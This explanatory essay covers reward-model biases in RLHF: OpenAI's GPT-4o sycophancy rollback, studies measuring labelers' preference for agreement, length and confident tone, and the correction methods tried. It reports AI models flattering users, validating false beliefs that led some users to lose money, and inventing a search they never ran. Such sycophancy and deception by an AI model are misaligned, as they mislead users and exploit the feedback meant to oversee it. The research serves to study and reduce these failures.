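The update then went through OpenAI's usual review. Tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and the small number of users who got the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch review. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

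OpenAI's explanation of the cause is much less certain than its record of its own decisions. In April, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In May, in what it called an "early assessment", it suggested that the changes may have caused the problem in combination. It believed that they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed.

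OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. A later study from Meta makes a broad effect more plausible. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 language models and found that placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

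OpenAI did not explain how it turned the ratings into a reward. A thumbs-up rates a single answer rather than comparing two, so the reward may not have come from a Bradley-Terry model. But any reward learned from people's approval can favor flattery.

After the rollback, OpenAI committed to treating problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its review, promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, and planned an optional trial phase in which users could give feedback before a launch.

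### How a slight preference grows

Small differences in what labelers choose can lead a reward model to score flattery higher. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

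Bhattacharjee's team measured this preference in three datasets. A language model graded how strongly each answer agreed with the user's claims, and the team compared the answer people chose with the one they rejected:

| Dataset | Chosen answer agreed more | Equal | Chosen answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dialogue data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
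| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When one answer agreed with the user more than the other, people chose it about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Much of this preference is reasonable, because users are often right. For accurate factual claims, the more agreeable answer led by about 14 percentage points in Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena. More worryingly, when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable answer still led by 23 points in Chatbot Arena and by 3 in Anthropic's data, though it trailed by 2 in Community Alignment.

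A reward model may learn such a trait because agreement with the user helps predict human preferences and is easier to detect than correctness, which takes knowledge of the subject to check. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "survivor features" for traits like this, which remain when training compresses many criteria into one score. This explanation is a hypothesis, but the trait itself is easy to find. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five reward models they tested then favored the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

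Optimization can make a policy strongly favor behavior that labelers only slightly prefer. Suppose two answers differ only in that one agrees with the user, and 59% of labelers choose that one. The Bradley-Terry model scores the agreeing answer higher by ln(0.59/0.41) = 0.36. If the starting policy agrees 10% of the time, training with a KL penalty constant β of 1 raises this to 14%. With the same labeler preference but a β of 0.1, training raises it to 81%.

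### When optimization increases sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the starting policy's possible answers into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it. Under light optimization, endorsement becomes more common if the endorsing answers have a higher average score than the correcting ones. Under stronger optimization, endorsement grows if this holds:

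average of e^(score/β) for endorsing answers > average of e^(score/β) for correcting answers

The exponential gives extra weight to very high scores, so stronger optimization can reverse the change in how often the model endorses the belief. Suppose every endorsing answer scores 1, while 10% of the correcting answers score 3 and the rest score 0. With β at 2, endorsement becomes more common. With β at 0.5, optimization is stronger, and endorsement becomes rarer because the few high-scoring corrections outweigh the endorsing answers. A few flattering answers with extremely high scores could have the opposite effect. The change is small in either direction if the starting policy almost never endorses the belief.

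The scores come from labelers' choices. If those choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the endorsing answers have the higher average score exactly when the average log-odds of labelers choosing them over corrections is positive. Endorsing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still score lower on average. Suppose 90% of them beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% are clumsy and win only 1% of the time. Endorsing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average score is about 0.1 lower than that of corrections.

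Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models on factual questions, adding a mistaken guess from the user or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the supportive answers had the higher average score. When the team then used best-of-n sampling with a different policy, sycophantic answers became more common on those prompts as n grew and less common on the others.

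The condition therefore predicted the direction of change in both groups, and for most prompts optimization made the answers more truthful. The 30–40% figure is less certain because the reward models were small (0.4 to 7 billion parameters) and the instructions probably changed the style of the answers as well as their content. Some of the difference in scores may come from the reward models giving higher scores to an encouraging tone.

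The theory also gives the smallest penalty that would stop endorsement from increasing:

penalty = β × ln(average e^(score/β) for endorsing answers / average e^(score/β) for correcting answers)

In the example with β at 2, the penalty is 0.40, which training would subtract from the score of every answer that endorses the false belief. If the formula gives a negative number, no penalty is needed. Developers would need a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and a policy might learn to get around the detector. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training.

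They also conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, because that person often believes the mistakes in it. Thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT come from the people who wrote the prompts. Nobody has yet tested the conjecture with a controlled experiment.

### Longer answers

Researchers have measured the effect of length, a similar trait, in more detail. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained policies on three datasets. To find how much of the gain in reward came from longer answers, they compared scores before and after training among answers of similar length. Only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, a question-answering dataset, compared with 27% on a dialogue dataset and 53% on technical questions, where answers were already close to the length limit.

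The 2% is a rough estimate because the average WebGPT answer grew from 100 tokens to 230, leaving few answers of similar length to compare between the two policies. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, length still accounted for all but 15% of the gain.

The team then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a policy trained on the real reward model. On the dialogue data, the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges were language models simulating human preferences, and they may have favored long answers too. But picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on the dialogue data, even though those answers were longer than the length-trained policy's. Training for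 length must therefore have changed something else about the answers, perhaps by making them more descriptive.

The WebGPT reward model's scores correlated with answer length at 0.72. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data so that longer answers had no advantage, the correlation disappeared, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%. Much of the reward model's ability to predict people's choices had probably come from length.

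Later developers tried to remove the bias toward length, and some overcorrected. Fein and colleagues gave five reward models a wrong answer to a math problem alongside either a concise correct answer or a wordy correct one. An older reward model favored wordiness, but several newer ones penalized it, so they preferred the wrong answer more often when the correct one was wordy than when it was concise.

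To fix this, the team found the direction in a reward model's internal representation that separates wordy answers from concise ones, and removed it before the final layer calculated the score. In best-of-64 sampling, this improved the length-adjusted win rate for four of the five reward models. It also raised average accuracy on math problems from 62.1% to 62.8%. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

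*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) corrects for length by fitting a curve to the relationship between length and score, since a straight line may remove too much at some lengths and too little at others. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) instead adjusts individual neurons, which improved accuracy on pairs where length is misleading and maintained overall performance. Older corrections often improved accuracy on those pairs but reduced it where length was a good guide.

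It isn't always clear what a correction should achieve. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that its new method had the best win rate after adjustment for length, but a rival had a higher win rate without it. Which method is better depends on whether people want the extra words.

Correcting for length can also create other problems. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small policy with a recent Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token. With the largest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. On open-ended factual questions, however, accuracy fell from 56% to 41%, while average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Neither figure changed when the policy was trained without the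 penalty, so the penalty caused the change. A likely reason is that shorter answers leave out expressions of doubt.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can reliably show whether a bias has disappeared or only moved elsewhere. To tell the difference, developers have to examine the trained policy's answers and measure several traits at once. The team reviewed 30 published works on corrections, including an earlier one of their own, and none reported enough to rule out that the bias had moved.

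### Confident mistakes

In 2022, Anthropic's researchers found a case in which a reward model favored false confidence. The test prompt asked for help understanding how the US presidential election works. In the better answer, the assistant admitted that it didn't know and suggested a Google search. In the worse one, it falsely claimed to have done the search and gave a fluent explanation with errors, including a total of 270 electors. (There are 538, and a candidate needs 270 votes to win.) The reward model gave the worse answer a much higher score.

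The reward model was right about 86% of the pairs in that test, but its three most confident mistakes were all of this kind. Unfamiliar writing may have contributed, because the researchers wrote both election answers themselves and the model had been trained only on answers from language models.

The labelers had a similar weakness. Anthropic had told them that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. They often preferred answers with broken links, which they could have caught with a single click.

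Newer reward models still penalize doubt. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers, and the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer stated with doubt. Removing the internal direction associated with uncertainty reduced this bias and left average accuracy on RewardBench 2 at 70.1%. The same approach did not work for sycophancy, because it also reduced agreement with users who were right.

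### Wrong predictions and regrettable choices

A reward model can mispredict what people choose, or it can correctly predict choices that differ from what they would want on reflection. The invented search could be an example of either, depending on whether it would have fooled labelers too. The dead links are a clearer example of the second, because labelers did choose those answers but presumably few would have done so after clicking the links.

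Validation accuracy can reveal a reward model's wrong predictions if the new comparisons include the kind of answer it misjudges, but it can't reveal regrettable choices, because it counts every choice as correct. If 59% of labelers choose the agreeable answer in pairs that differ only in agreement, a reward model that scores flattery higher is 59% accurate on those pairs, and one that scores correction higher is 41% accurate. More data of the same kind would reinforce the model's preference for flattery. A second reward model trained on the other half of the data, as in Anthropic's split-data test, would have the same preference.

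The GPT-4o update looks at least partly like a case of users preferring something they would later regret. The A/B tests recorded the reactions of real users, so a reward model's mistakes can't explain why those users seemed to like the update. But OpenAI did not report asking them again later, and it was the company itself that judged the update to be bad for users.

Better evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (2026). Sharma, McCain and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by confirming a user's story of being persecuted or writing a message for them to send to a partner. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, exchanges with moderate or severe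 potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average.

In about 50 cases, people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and they often regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". The study did not link these regrets to earlier ratings by the same people, so it doesn't show how often someone approves of an answer and later changes their mind. The high ratings could also reflect a lasting wish to let the model decide. The team also found that a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers did not reliably discourage such exchanges.

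### Can better feedback help?

One could reply that the problem is how developers collect feedback, and that clearer instructions, expert judges or a delay before rating would bring people's choices closer to what they want on reflection.

The differences between datasets partly support this reply. Community Alignment showed almost no overall preference for agreement, and its participants slightly preferred less agreement with invalid moral and personal claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that its procedure may have encouraged people to think about values, while Chatbot Arena's voters may have just picked the answer they liked. The datasets also differ in prompts, language models and participants, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the procedure.

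Instructions to labelers probably help somewhat. Anthropic's researchers thought that telling labelers to reward honesty explained some of the improvement in their policies' honesty, but the same labelers still chose answers with dead links. Labelers can't reward accuracy if they don't check the claims. Experts may notice more. OpenAI's expert testers sensed a problem that the A/B tests missed, although they did not identify it as sycophancy.

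Shapira and colleagues think their results support replacing some human judgments with explicit rules or supervision by AI models. But this can bring the problem back if the rules reward the wrong thing. Bhattacharjee's team trained a small policy with a language model as the judge, using scoring rules that emphasized values such as empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, its rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher than when the rules played those values down. The team had picked values likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

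Delayed feedback has the least evidence behind it. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, but neither of its accounts includes results. A short delay before asking for feedback would probably have caught the messages that Claude's users regretted immediately. It would have helped less in another group of about 50 cases, in which users adopted conspiracy theories or other false beliefs that Claude had validated. Some of them lost money or damaged relationships as a result, but most still held the beliefs when the conversation ended and would probably have rated the answers highly.
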